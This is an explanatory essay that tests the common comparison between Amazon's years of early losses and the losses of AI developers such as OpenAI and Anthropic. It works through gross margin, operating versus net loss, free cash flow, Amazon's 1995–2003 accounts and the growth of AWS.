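# Amazon's early losses and later profits as a comparison for AI companies

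## The Amazon comparison and the accounting behind it

Amazon began in the mid-1990s as an online bookshop, lost money every year until 2003, and earned $77 billion in 2025. People often cite this history when someone points out that a fast-growing technology company is losing money. Lately they have cited it about AI developers, firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train their own large AI models and sell the use of them. These firms' main expense is compute, the computing power of specialised chips in data centres. They pay for it first in training, which produces a model that has not yet earned anything, and again in inference, which is running the finished model each time somebody uses it. Whether Amazon's history is a guide to theirs depends on which claim people use it to support and which of several quite different numbers they call a loss.

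### How people use the comparison

In April 2026 Packy McCormick, who writes the business newsletter Not Boring, described a Twitter exchange about OpenAI. One person was amazed that the company could raise $122 billion without a single business that worked. Another replied that it had several, with billions of dollars in revenue. When the first objected that none of them made a profit, the second answered, "You could have said the same thing about Amazon!" McCormick's essay, *Bad Analogies*, rebuts that comparison. He had spent six years in the same industry as WeWork, an office-rental company that went bankrupt in 2023 and whose defenders had also invoked Amazon. That experience seems to have left him with little patience for the argument.

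Executives and investors make the comparison too. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, compared her company with Amazon at a London conference in March 2025, in a conversation published as Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar on the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence*. Two months later, *Trends Artificial Intelligence*, a slide report from the venture capital firm BOND, listed "we'll make it up on volume" among the most dangerous things anyone can say in business, then put Amazon first among the technology companies for which the approach had worked. When journalists raise the comparison, they tend to qualify it. Nolan (2026), in *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance*, noted that Amazon stayed unprofitable for years after going public in 1997, but was not burning billions of dollars a year at that point, as OpenAI was.

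### Three claims

These people use the Amazon comparison to make at least three different claims, which need very different amounts of evidence.

The weak claim is that losses alone do not show a business to be bad. Amazon is enough to establish this, because it lost money and was a good business. McCormick accepts the claim, writing that losing money does not definitely make the AI developers bad businesses. But the claim does not show that a business losing money is a good one. WeWork also lost money, and anyone who bought its shares on the strength of the weak claim would have lost the investment.

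The middle claim is that the losses pay for something that later lowers the company's costs or keeps its rivals out. In BOND's account, Amazon, Uber and Tesla burned cash for years and used it to build technical advantages and network effects (a service with network effects becomes more useful to each customer as others join). BOND does not extend this conclusion to AI developers, because training costs are rising while the models of different companies converge in quality and the price of using them falls. To BOND, selling general-purpose language models looks, for now, like a commodity business "with venture-scale burn".

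That was in May 2025, when BOND put Anthropic's yearly revenue at about $2 billion. Anthropic has since taken in $17 billion in a single quarter, so demand is no longer in doubt. Rivals might still take its customers, though, and here McCormick's objection still has force. He argues that Amazon had plenty of competitors in selling books, but none that followed its strategy of building an unmatched delivery network, cutting prices and using the extra sales to extend the network again. If the strategy worked, Amazon would be the only company with such a network. AI developers, by contrast, are all buying compute to train stronger models at the same time. If their models improve at about the same rate, the spending leaves none of them alone in the market. McCormick allows one exception, that a developer could pull away from the rest if its models became good enough at improving themselves.

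The strong claim is that AI developers will find a high-margin business as Amazon did with cloud computing, renting computers and software to other companies through Amazon Web Services (AWS). Friar's remarks come closest to it. She said OpenAI was creating a good deal of intellectual property in data-centre design and meant to own it. She asked her audience to imagine that Amazon had handed the work to an outside company such as Google when its shops were thriving and AWS was just taking shape, and noted that AWS now had operating margins of 38%. Elon Musk had cited the same precedent in 2023, when he suggested that Tesla might one day sell the use of Dojo, its own supercomputer, as Amazon sold web services.

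Friar's argument is a sensible enough reason to keep valuable technology in-house. As a forecast of profit, though, it assumes without proof that OpenAI's data-centre technology is the beginning of another AWS. Many companies keep their technology in-house and never turn it into a second business.

### A loss that shrinks with sales and a loss that grows

To make the weak claim precise, Timothy B. Lee (2026), a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, imagines a coffee shop in *How to think about AI company finances*. The shop pays $6,000 a month in rent and sells each cup for $4, of which $2 covers the beans. In its first month it sells 250 cups, takes in $1,000, spends $500 on beans and $6,000 on rent, and so loses $5,500. At 3,000 cups a month, the $2 margin on each cup adds up to the rent, and beyond that the shop makes money.

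Now change one number, so that an owner eager for customers sells the same cup for $1.50.

| Cups sold in a month | Result at $4 a cup | Result at $1.50 a cup |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | −$5,500 | −$6,125 |
| 500 | −$5,000 | −$6,250 |
| 3,000 | $0 | −$7,500 |
| 6,000 | +$6,000 | −$9,000 |

The two shops look much alike in the first month, but their *unit economics* differ. Unit economics are what one more sale earns after the costs that sale causes. The $4 shop gains $2 on each sale, while the $1.50 shop loses 50 cents. *Gross margin* applies the same idea to a company's whole revenue. It is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what the company sold, before subtracting research, marketing, rent and other overheads. The $4 shop has a gross margin of 50%, and the $1.50 shop has one of minus 33%.

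A company with sound unit economics can report bigger losses every year. Suppose the $4 shop opens two more branches after a year and four more a year later, and that each grows as the original did. In month 13 the first shop earns $500 while the two new ones lose $5,500 each, so the company loses $10,500. In month 25 it loses $14,500, its worst month so far, although every branch more than a year old is making a profit. Lee imagines an analyst concluding that the company loses more money as it grows, which is true but quite misleading.

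Lee's real cases are Amazon and MoviePass. Amazon's gross margin was 21% in 2001, while it was still losing money. MoviePass sold a $9.95 monthly subscription that let people see a film in the cinema every day, and it bought the tickets at full price. In the first half of 2018 it collected $121 million from subscribers and spent $313 million on tickets, a gross margin of minus 159%. Its chief executive, Mitch Lowe, defended the losses by pointing to Amazon.

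A positive gross margin is necessary for this kind of recovery but does not guarantee it. A shop with a gross profit of 10 cents a cup would have to sell 60,000 cups a month to pay Lee's rent. His example also assumes that the seventh branch costs no more to open than the first, which may be where an AI developer differs most from a coffee chain. The developer's equivalent of a new branch is a new model, and BOND says the cost of training the most powerful models is climbing into the billions of dollars. If each new model costs several times as much as the one before, the profits from older models may never cover the cost of new ones.

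### One quarter, several results

The coffee chain can also show how a single company can report a profit, a loss and a far larger loss for the same quarter. Suppose it has three shops and sells 15,000 cups in the quarter. It has spent $12,000 developing new drinks and $80,000 on coffee machines that should last five years. Accountants spread the price of the machines over their expected life as *depreciation*, here $4,000 a quarter, instead of charging it all to the quarter of purchase.

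| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $60,000 |
| Beans | −$30,000 |
| Gross profit | $30,000 |
| Rent | −$54,000 |
| Developing new drinks | −$12,000 |
| Depreciation of the machines | −$4,000 |
| Operating loss | −$40,000 |
| Rise in the value of an investor's right to shares | −$300,000 |
| Net loss | −$340,000 |

The *operating loss* is revenue minus all running costs, including research, before interest, tax and changes in the value of financing. The *net loss* is what remains after every item, and most of this chain's net loss comes from a change in the value of its financing. An early investor lent the chain money in return for the right to swap the loan for shares at a price they agreed at the time. The chain's shares have since risen, so that right is now worth $300,000 more. The chain records the right as an obligation at its current value, so it must book the increase as a loss,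 even though no cash changes hands. A company can therefore report a larger net loss because investors have come to value it more highly.

Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reported that Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and attributed it largely to computing costs. Sirois (2026), in *Everyone Sees Anthropic’s $104B Loss*, an investor's commentary on the first nine months of the year, pointed instead to an item below the operating line. Computing costs are recorded above that line, so the operating loss is the figure to check before blaming them. Clark (2026), in *OpenAI's $38 Billion Loss Raises Bigger Questions About AI Economics*, explained that accounting charges from OpenAI's restructuring swelled its 2025 net loss of $38.5 billion.

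For this reason Prof G Media's *How Unprofitable Is AI Really* prefers the operating result, because companies have a harder time making it look better. Many still try by publishing an *adjusted* loss that leaves out pay in shares, and some of OpenAI's defenders count that pay as a one-off item. But a company that pays its staff partly in shares will do so again next year, and would have to replace the shares with cash if it stopped.

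*Free cash flow* is the cash that comes in from operations minus the cash spent on buildings and equipment. The chain took $60,000 from customers and paid $96,000 for beans, rent and new drinks, then another $80,000 for the machines, so its free cash flow was minus $116,000. That is nearly three times its operating loss and about a third of its net loss. Credit from suppliers would reduce the outflow. If the chain pays for beans one quarter late, it pays last quarter's $20,000 bill instead of this quarter's $30,000 bill and keeps $10,000 more in cash for now. Accountants call this arrangement, in which customers pay before the company pays its suppliers, *negative working capital*. It means that growth brings in cash, and McCormick counts it among the main reasons Amazon could afford to expand as it did.

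Writers often confuse net losses with negative free cash flow. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s forecast $143 billion loss raises stakes for AI monetization* uses "loss" for a Deutsche Bank forecast of OpenAI's cumulative negative free cash flow from 2024 to 2029. The same article says Amazon burned about $1 billion on its path to profitability, while BOND adds up Amazon's net losses from 1997 to 2003 and gets about $3 billion. OpenAI's forecast is 143 times the first figure and 48 times the second, but the second ratio divides cash flow by an accounting loss. McCormick makes a similar mistake in writing that Uber "burned" $9.1 billion in 2022. That was Uber's net loss, and EMARKETER dates Uber's consistently positive free cash flow from the same year.

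### Could it be profitable if it had to be?

None of these figures alone separates Amazon from MoviePass, although gross margin comes close. In *When good money goes bad*, a June essay in Fortune, McDonald (2026) proposed a more direct test, which is whether the company has a workable route to profit that it could take if forced to.

Rory McDonald, who teaches at the University of Virginia's business school, drew the test from a theory by his late colleague Clayton Christensen and Michael Raynor. They argued that what matters about an investor's money is the expectation attached to it. Good money for a new venture is "patient for growth but impatient for profit", because it makes the founders find out early whether customers will pay a real price. Money that is impatient for growth pushes the venture towards the largest and most obvious markets, where rich incumbents are already investing.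 The venture builds up costs ahead of its revenue, and soon those costs are too high for it to pursue the small opportunities that might have worked. McDonald adds that selling shares at a valuation near $1 trillion means accepting money that must be impatient for growth. Anthropic has since done something similar in its IPO, at $83 a share on 19 November 2026. Amazon, one of its largest partners, is now a part-owner (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*), and Anthropic is one of the companies that people defend by comparing them to Amazon.

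McDonald calls Amazon the counterexample everyone reaches for, but says it meets his test because early on, if perhaps not on its first day, it had a way of making money inside the business and chose growth instead. He grants that rushing to get big can make sense without this when network effects or the difficulty of switching suppliers give one company the whole market, but he thinks such markets are much rarer than founders claim. Lee thinks they are common in technology. Much of the disagreement over AI developers' losses is about whether AI is one of these markets.

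The coffee chain passes McDonald's test easily, because if it stopped opening branches, the newest ones would cover their rent within a year. The $1.50 shop fails, because it has no expansion to stop and can only raise its price and risk losing customers. For an AI developer, the obvious thing to stop is training new models. A coffee chain keeps its existing customers when it stops opening branches, but a developer that stops training might lose customers to a rival's newer model. Its reduced costs should therefore be compared with the revenue it would still have a year or two after the cut.

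## Amazon's retail losses, 1995 to 2003

Amazon faced something close to McDonald's test in 2001. That spring, *Jeff Bezos' 2000 letter to shareholders* (Bezos, 2001) reported that the shares had lost more than 80% of their value in a year, so raising new money would have been expensive. Amazon closed a warehouse, cut 1,300 jobs and made a small profit in the last quarter. By then it had lost nearly $2.9 billion. The makeup of those losses matters because a company can stop some kinds of spending much more easily than others.

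The table's figures are in millions of dollars. Those through 1998 come from Amazon (2000), the annual report for 1999. Those for 1999 to 2001 come from Amazon's *2001 Annual Report*, and those for 2002 and 2003 come from Amazon (2004), the annual report for 2003.

| Year | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating result | Net result | Cash from operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 0.5 | 20.0% | −0.3 | −0.3 | – |
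| 1996 | 15.7 | 22.0% | −6.4 | −6.2 | – |
| 1997 | 148 | 19.5% | −33 | −31 | – |
| 1998 | 610 | 21.9% | −109 | −125 | +31 |
| 1999 | 1,640 | 17.7% | −606 | −720 | −91 |
| 2000 | 2,762 | 23.7% | −864 | −1,411 | −130 |
| 2001 | 3,122 | 25.6% | −412 | −567 | −120 |
| 2002 | 3,933 | 25.2% | +64 | −149 | +174 |
| 2003 | 5,264 | 23.9% | +271 | +35 | +392 |

The net losses from 1995 to 2002 add up to $3.01 billion, in line with BOND's total, and nine-tenths of that sum fell in 1999, 2000 and 2001. Gross margin was positive in every year, so Amazon was never in MoviePass's position. (Amazon's own figure for 2001 is above the 21% that Lee gives, which only strengthens his point.)

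Amazon's first profits depended on currency gains. For the last quarter of 2001, Amazon (2002) reported net income of $5 million on sales of $1.12 billion, and said it would have made a loss without a currency gain on bonds it had sold in euros. CNN Money (2002) considered the results good under regular accounting and "downright attractive" on Amazon's adjusted measure, a profit of $59 million before interest. In 2003, Amazon's first profitable year, a $36 million gain came from a decision to settle debts between its own subsidiaries in different currencies. Without it, Amazon would have made a small loss for the year, and it told shareholders not to regard the profit as a "material positive event". But the euro bonds also caused $140 million in currency losses that year, so currency effects distorted net income in both directions.

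The operating result is the better evidence of recovery because it excludes currency gains and losses. However, part of its improvement in 2002 came from a new accounting rule, which removed most of a $181 million yearly charge for companies Amazon had bought.

### What the losses paid for

Amazon's reports break the $2.7 billion net loss of 1999 to 2001 into enough pieces to show where it came from.

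| Source of the loss, 1999 to 2001 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Running the shops, including technology and marketing | 714 |
| Pay in shares | 60 |
| Writing off the price of companies Amazon had bought | 901 |
| Closures in 2001, other write-offs and deal costs | 206 |
| Interest, less interest earned | 250 |
| Stakes in other start-ups, less other gains | 556 |
| Change of accounting method | 11 |

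Only about a quarter of Amazon's loss came from running its shops. The largest part was the cost of acquisitions such as Alexa Internet, which tracked web use. Accounting rules at the time required a buyer to deduct most of the purchase price from its income over the following years, and these deductions used no cash when Amazon recorded them.

Amazon's investments in start-ups failed. It put $60 million into Kozmo.com, a delivery service, in 1999 and lost all of it when the firm announced its closure in April 2001. Living.com, a furniture seller, went bankrupt in 2000, and Amazon also wrote down its holding in Webvan, an online grocer. Some of these firms had paid Amazon for a place on its website, partly in their own shares. Amazon counted $79 million of such payments as revenue in 2000, which made that year's sales and gross margin look somewhat better than its retail business justified.

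The warehouses turned out much better. Amazon had two at the end of 1997, with 285,000 square feet in total. In 1999 it added six in the United States, bringing its American space to 3.8 million square feet, and opened others in Britain and Germany. Its spending on buildings and equipment rose from $28 million in 1998 to $287 million in 1999. The new space was partly idle at first, and Amazon (2000) reported that the cost of fulfilment (storing, picking and packing goods, answering customers and processing card payments) rose from 10% of sales in the last quarter of 1998 to 16% a year later.

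Amazon's spending on buildings and equipment then fell to $135 million in 2000 and to between $39 million and $50 million in each of the next three years, while revenue in 2003 was more than three times that of 1999. Over the same period, fulfilment costs fell to 9% of sales. In 2004 Amazon still had only seven fulfilment centres in the United States. It had bought capacity ahead of demand, and demand filled that capacity without another round of spending on the same scale. To get the same effect, an AI developer would need a model that could keep attracting customers for four years.

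### Whether an order covered its own costs

Amazon's gross profit excludes fulfilment costs, so Amazon could have a positive gross margin and still lose money on an order. The next table subtracts fulfilment and then marketing costs from gross profit, in millions of dollars. Small differences are due to rounding.

| | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | 291 | 656 | 799 | 993 | 1,257 |
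| Fulfilment | −237 | −415 | −374 | −392 | −477 |
| Left after fulfilment | 53 | 241 | 424 | 600 | 780 |
| Marketing | −176 | −180 | −138 | −125 | −123 |
| Left after marketing | −123 | 61 | 286 | 475 | 657 |

In each full year, even 1999, the average order covered its own costs. This is a strict test because it counts all fulfilment costs, including some, such as warehouse rent, that do not rise with each order. But in the last quarter of 1999, gross profit was $88 million and fulfilment cost $107 million. Amazon had bought too much of some goods and shipped many orders in several parcels. Charges of $39 million on its stock account for the whole shortfall, so it was due more to problems that Christmas season than to prices too low to ever cover costs.

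The $61 million left after marketing in 2000 depended on fees from partner companies, including the start-ups that paid in shares. Without the $116 million of gross profit from services to these partners, orders did not cover marketing until 2001, but they covered it comfortably from then on.

Amazon lost little on the goods themselves, and only in new product lines. It began selling electronics and toys in July 1999 and tools that November, and its electronics, tools and kitchen business made a gross loss of $20 million on sales of $151 million that year. By 2001 the business had a gross margin of 14%, but its running costs were still far higher than its gross profit. TWICE, a trade paper for consumer electronics, recorded adjusted operating losses of $269.9 million for the business in 2000 and $140.7 million in 2001. The 2001 loss was three times the adjusted loss of the whole company.

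Books paid for much of this spending. Amazon's American bookshop made an adjusted profit in the last quarter of 1999, when the company was spending most heavily. Two years later the American books, music and video business earned an adjusted $63.9 million in a quarter, according to Publishers Weekly's *Book Group Posts Solid Sales Gains at Amazon* (2002). Publishers Weekly's *Amazon.com Has Solid Finish to Good Year* (2003) put its earnings for 2002 at $211.4 million on sales of $1.87 billion. These figures strongly support McDonald's view that Amazon had a way of making money and chose growth instead, at least from late 1999. For the earlier period, the evidence shows only that gross profit exceeded fulfilment costs.

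Customers also became worth more to Amazon as it used more of its warehouse capacity. The number of customer accounts rose from 6.2 million to 16.9 million in 1999, and Amazon spent about $16 on marketing for each new account. After paying for goods, delivery and fulfilment, it kept about $4 for each customer it served in 1999 and about $17 in 2001. Amazon would recover the marketing cost of an account in four years at the 1999 rate and in one year at the 2001 rate. Repeat customers placed 64% of orders at the end of 1998 and 75% at the end of 2000, so most orders did not depend on finding new customers.

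McCormick's Not Boring essay describes Amazon as a business with high fixed costs in which each additional customer became cheaper to serve, and contrasts it with AI models, which use compute to answer each question. The difference is real but smaller than he suggests. In 2003 Amazon spent $76 of every $100 in revenue on goods and shipping, and those costs rose with each order. Its fixed costs were small enough for sales to outgrow them. An AI developer with much higher gross margins than a bookshop could still fail to outgrow its fixed costs if they rose as fast as its sales.

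### Cash from customers before suppliers

Amazon used far less cash than its losses imply, partly because customers paid it before it had to pay its suppliers. In 2002 its stock turned over 19 times, so goods spent about 19 days in the warehouse. The balance sheet in Amazon (2003) suggests that money from card companies and others took at most a week more to arrive. Amazon therefore had the customer's money about 26 days after the goods came in, and could use it for another 26 days before paying suppliers on day 52.

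Goods and shipping cost Amazon $2.94 billion in 2002, or $8.1 million a day, so 26 days of those costs came to about $209 million. In 2003 the cost rose to $4.01 billion, or $11 million a day, and 26 days came to $285 million. Growth alone therefore released about $76 million in cash, before any profit on the extra sales. The change in year-end balances, which are taken just after the Christmas peak, was larger. Amazon owed suppliers $202 million more than a year earlier and held $91 million more stock, a difference of $111 million.

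This source of cash shrinks when growth slows. Changes in working capital brought in $224 million in 1999, when sales grew by 169%, $178 million in 2000, when they grew by 68%, and $36 million in 2001, when they grew by 13%. Amazon was also paying suppliers sooner, taking about 72 days at the end of 1999, 60 at the end of 2000 and 49 at the end of 2001. It attributed the 2001 drop partly to selling more electronics, whose makers gave it less time to pay. At that year's rate of purchases, paying 11 days sooner reduced Amazon's cash by about $70 million.

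Amazon's cash flow swung widely around Christmas because shoppers paid in December and Amazon paid its suppliers in the new year. Operations generated $248 million in cash in the last quarter of 2000 and used $407 million in the first quarter of 2001.

### The letters of 1997 and 2004

People who cite Amazon to defend losses often also cite Bezos's first letter to shareholders, which Amazon reprinted every year. Bezos wrote that growth came first because scale was central to the business. If Amazon had to choose between making its accounts look good and maximising the present value of future cash, he wrote, "we'll take the cash flows". He also promised to measure the return on each programme and drop those that did not earn enough. He was therefore defending reported losses only when they led to more cash later.

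In the 2004 letter, Bezos explained that Amazon's chosen measure was free cash flow per share, because a share is a claim on future cash and earnings do not turn directly into cash. He illustrated this with an imaginary transport business that buys a machine to carry passengers. His figures imply that the machine costs $160 million, lasts four years and brings in $50 million a year after running costs. Depreciation is $40 million a year, so the accounts show an annual profit of $10 million per machine. Amazon's table then compares growth rates over four years.

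| Growth in years 2, 3 and 4 | Machines in year 4 | Total earnings | Total free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $40 million | $40 million |
| 100%, 50%, 33% | 4 | $100 million | −$140 million |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 8 | $150 million | −$530 million |

The faster the business grows, the better its earnings look and the more cash it uses. Even a single machine is a poor investment, because its $40 million surplus arrives too slowly to give investors the 12% a year they want.

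Amazon's retail business needed little capital, unlike the machine-based business described in its 2004 shareholder letter. In 2003 it needed only $46 million of buildings and equipment to support $5.3 billion of sales. Amazon (2004) reports free cash flow of $346 million for that year, against net income of $35 million. Amazon told shareholders that free cash flow rose to $477 million the following year. The machine in the letter is expensive, wears out in four years, and must be bought again for every increase in customers, so it looks more like a rack of AI chips than a warehouse. Amazon faced the same problem later, when its fast-growing cloud business began to reduce free cash flow. The 2004 letter offers little support to an AI developer with growing revenue and heavily negative free cash flow, unless the developer can show that its spending will slow while the revenue stays.

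Amazon's early losses were modest when measured by free cash flow, Bezos's preferred measure. In *Tech's 4 Biggest Cash Burners Have Torn Through $23.9 Billion Combined*, published in Fortune, Tully (2019) used the first published accounts of several technology companies and found that Amazon's free cash flow totaled minus $10.6 million from 1994 to 1997 and minus $813 million from 1999 to 2001. It was slightly positive in 1998, when the company lost $125 million. By 2019, Tesla, Uber, Lyft and Snap had together used $23.9 billion in cash, more than 20 times what Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google had used together in their early years.

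Amazon's cash outflow was also smaller relative to its sales, at about 11% from 1999 to 2001, compared with 73% for Snap from 2017 to early 2019. Tully's figures show that Amazon is no precedent for losses financed with tens of billions of dollars of other people's money. They don't show that heavy spenders fail, and Uber's free cash flow turned positive three years after his article.

### How close Amazon came to running out

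Amazon was still in danger. It had borrowed heavily while its share price was high, selling $326 million of bonds in May 1998 and, in February 1999, $1.25 billion of convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares. On 16 February 2000 it sold another €690 million of convertible bonds (about $681 million) at 6.875% interest. Its shares traded as high as $91.50 that quarter, but they had fallen as low as $32.47 by the end of June and fell below $6 in the autumn of 2001.

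At the end of June 2000, Amazon's liabilities exceeded the book value of its assets by $278 million (Amazon, 2000). That month Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at Lehman Brothers, warned that Amazon could run out of cash within about a year. Computerworld New Zealand's *Amazon reports higher revenues fourth quarter* quoted a less pessimistic analyst at Gomez Advisors, who expected a difficult year but thought the brand and the warehouses would keep the company viable.

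BOND places Amazon's "near death moment" in the fourth quarter of 2000, when the company lost $545 million on sales of $972 million. But write-downs of acquisitions and investments made up $339 million of that loss, according to Amazon's *Fourth Quarter 2000 Pro Forma Operating Loss Improves* (2001). The adjusted operating loss was $60 million, and operations brought in $248 million in cash that quarter.

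The next quarter was the dangerous one, because Amazon had to pay its suppliers for Christmas. It began 2001 with $1.1 billion in cash and securities. Without the euro bonds it would have had about $420 million, and the business used $407 million in the next three months. This estimate is rough, because without the bonds Amazon would have paid less interest and might have cut costs sooner. Still, it suggests that Suria's forecast failed largely because Amazon had sold the bonds a few months before he made it. Total assets fell from $2.1 billion to $1.5 billion in the quarter, according to Amazon's *Form 10-Q for the Period Ended 03/31/2001* (2001).

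The terms of the debt also helped, because almost none of the $2.1 billion that Amazon owed at the end of 2001 fell due before 2008. Until then it had little to pay but interest, which was roughly $110 million to $136 million a year. S&P Global Ratings' *Amazon.com Fourth Quarter 2000 Financial Results* (2001) left the company's rating at B, well below investment grade, with a stable outlook.

On 30 January 2001, Amazon announced that it would cut 1,300 jobs, about 15% of its workforce. It closed a warehouse in McDonough, Georgia, which it had added in 1999, and customer service centres in Seattle and The Hague. It used its Seattle warehouse only when it needed the space. Amazon recorded $182 million in restructuring costs that year and paid $49 million in cash for the restructuring. It also raised some money by selling shares to America Online.

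The cuts do not explain the whole recovery, because the adjusted operating loss had already fallen from 17% of sales in the first quarter of 2000 to 6% in the fourth. In 2001 Amazon's spending on fulfilment, marketing, technology and administration fell by 13%, from $973 million to $844 million, while its sales rose by 13% and its customers increased from 20 million to 25 million. Growing while spending less is more than McDonald's test requires of a company.

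### Thin margins after 2003

Amazon's operating margin was about 5% in 2003 and did not rise steadily as sales grew. In 2022 it was only 2.4%, even with a large and profitable cloud business included. The company's explanation is that it gave the gains to customers. In the letter for 2001, Bezos described a loop in which lower costs pay for lower prices, lower prices bring more sales, and more sales spread the fixed costs further. In the letter for 2005, he wrote that free shipping and Prime, the delivery subscription, were "expensive in the short term". He expected them to eventually produce more free cash flow, which Amazon was trying to maximise.

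Shipping gives some idea of how much Amazon subsidized its customers. In 2003 it spent $136 million more on delivery than it charged, up from $19 million in 2001. Had it charged the full cost and lost no orders, its operating margin would have been nearly 8%. But it would have lost orders, and nobody knows how many because Amazon did not raise its prices to find out. A sceptic can fairly argue that if higher prices would have driven customers away, competition kept Amazon's margins thin, whatever its founder told shareholders. Amazon's reported company-wide operating margin rose to 10.8% in 2024, but this does not settle the question because cloud computing and advertising account for much of the profit.

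The best evidence that Amazon chose its thin margins comes from its older business, selling books, music and video in the United States. That business earned about 11% of its sales in 2002 on the adjusted measure, while Amazon was cutting prices. The company as a whole earned under 5% on the same measure because it was still spending on electronics and its shops abroad. So its margin was thin partly because of spending on expansion, which Amazon could have stopped. It is unknown how much more the company could have earned by charging higher prices.

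## Amazon Web Services, 2006 to 2026

In 2003, the year of Amazon's first annual profit, some of its staff proposed renting out computing to other companies. The resulting business, AWS, opened to the public in March 2006. Amazon's early losses therefore did not come from building AWS, though people who cite the company's history often write as if investors had accepted eight years of losses to build it.

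### What it sells and how it began

AWS rents out storage, computing and software, and customers pay for what they use. Its first widely available service, S3 (Simple Storage Service), stored files for 15 cents a gigabyte per month. In August 2006 Amazon added EC2 (Elastic Compute Cloud), which rented out computers for 10 cents an hour each. Until then a new company usually had to buy enough servers for its busiest day before it had any customers. GeekWire's *AWS at 20* (2026) describes a New York Times engineer who used a weekend of AWS computing to make the newspaper's scanned archive searchable. The engineer paid a couple of hundred dollars with a personal credit card, after the company had ruled the job out as too expensive.

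Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon Web Services, describes as a myth the popular story that Amazon began renting out servers because the ones it had bought for the Christmas rush sat idle the rest of the year. If the story were true, the cloud business would have been a cheap by-product of running shops, and any company with large data centres might hope for something similar.

People who built AWS reject the story that it began as a way to sell Amazon's spare server capacity. Benjamin Black, who wrote the original EC2 proposal with Chris Pinkham, called it "totally false" in Network World's *The myth about how Amazon's Web service started just won't die* and said Amazon had purpose-built every part of AWS. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a similar denial from Werner Vogels, Amazon's technology chief, who said AWS would have used up any spare capacity within two months of its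 launch. The story also has a practical flaw, because Amazon's retail business would have needed the servers back in December, when AWS customers were still using them.

Insiders who deny that AWS began with leftover machines have an obvious reason to prefer a story of foresight, but their agreement on this point is more convincing because they disagree about much else. Andy Jassy, who ran AWS and is now Amazon's chief executive, traces it to a meeting in the summer of 2003. Amazon's engineers were spending months building storage and databases from scratch for each project, and someone remarked that other companies probably had the same problem. Black says that he and Pinkham were trying to make Amazon's own systems easier to expand when they saw that outsiders might pay for the result. Pinkham's team then built EC2 in Cape Town, largely apart from the Seattle staff. Other veterans date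 the start to July 2002, when Amazon opened its product catalogue to outside programmers after nearly every senior manager in the room had opposed the idea.

In all these versions, the shops contributed engineers who had already struggled with the problem on a large, busy website. This gives some support to Sarah Friar's case for keeping data-centre knowledge inside OpenAI. But somebody at Amazon still had to propose a separate product, and the company had to buy machines for it.

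### An added business

Amazon published no separate results for AWS until April 2015. Before that, it had included AWS sales in a line called "North America, Other", along with credit cards and advertising (AWSInsider, 2015). AWS made up 86% of that line in 2014. Amazon (2015) reported that AWS had quarterly operating income of $265 million on sales of $1.57 billion, and had made profits in both previous years. Amazon's shares rose 15%. Dave Schappell, an early head of product at AWS who had left years before, told GeekWire he had assumed that Amazon was losing billions on it.

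The table's figures are in billions of dollars. The rows for 2013 and 2014 leave out stock-based compensation, which Amazon did not then divide among its businesses, so they make AWS look somewhat more profitable than it would if they included that expense, as the later rows do.

| Period | AWS revenue | AWS operating income | AWS margin | Amazon's operating income | AWS share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
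| 2013 | 3.11 | 0.67 | 21.7% | 1.99 | 34% |
| 2014 | 4.64 | 0.66 | 14.2% | 1.81 | 37% |
| 2015 | 7.88 | 1.51 | 19.1% | 2.23 | 67% |
| 2016 | 12.22 | 3.11 | 25.4% | 4.19 | 74% |
| 2024 | 107.6 | 39.8 | 37.0% | 68.6 | 58% |
| 2025 | 128.7 | 45.6 | 35.4% | 80.0 | 57% |
| July to September 2026 | 46.0 | 17.8 | 38.6% | 28.1 | 63% |

The figures for 2015 and 2016 come from Amazon (2017). Those for the latest quarter come from Amazon (2026) and from Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026), which rounds them less. AWS's operating income in 2016 was $3,108 million, the same as its revenue in 2013.

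AWS's share of Amazon's profit was so large in 2016 partly because the rest of the company earned little. Amazon's retail business outside North America lost $1.28 billion that year. By 2025 AWS's profit had grown almost fifteenfold, but its share had fallen to 57% because the rest of Amazon was earning more.

Amazon's sales outside AWS rose from $71 billion in 2013 to $124 billion in 2016 and $588 billion in 2025. These figures include advertising and fees from independent sellers as well as sales from Amazon's own shops. Even in the latest quarter, AWS accounted for only 23% of the company's sales. Amazon added the cloud to a retail business that already covered its costs. An AI developer that needs a second business to pay for its first is in a weaker position than Amazon was.

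The split between the businesses depends on Amazon's own accounting. Amazon divides the cost of shared technology by use and assigns most of it to AWS, a method its segment note for 2025 still describes. Outsiders cannot check the division, but only a very large error would matter. If Amazon had assigned another $5 billion of costs to AWS in 2025, AWS's margin would still have been about 32%.

### Why a business that needs so much equipment has a high margin

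AWS added about $96 billion of property in 2025, equal to three-quarters of its revenue for the year, according to quarterly figures that OpenCapital collects. Competition often eliminates profits in businesses with such high costs. AWS has kept a high margin partly because many customers share the same machines.

Suppose 100 customers each need 10 servers on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A cautious customer would buy enough for the average plus two standard deviations, or 30 servers. Together they would own 3,000 and use a third of them at a typical moment. If their busy times are unrelated, the swings in demand partly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of customers, to 10 × √100 = 100. Amazon can offer the same two-standard-deviation margin with 1,000 + 2 × 100 = 1,200 servers. It could charge its customers half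 of what 3,000 servers would have cost them and still collect 25% more than it paid for its own.

Real customers are less independent than this, and many are busy at the same times of day, so the actual saving is smaller. It shrinks further when they all want more at once. In his 2026 shareholder letter, Jassy wrote that AWS could not meet all demand, and that two large customers had asked to buy its entire 2026 capacity of one kind of chip.

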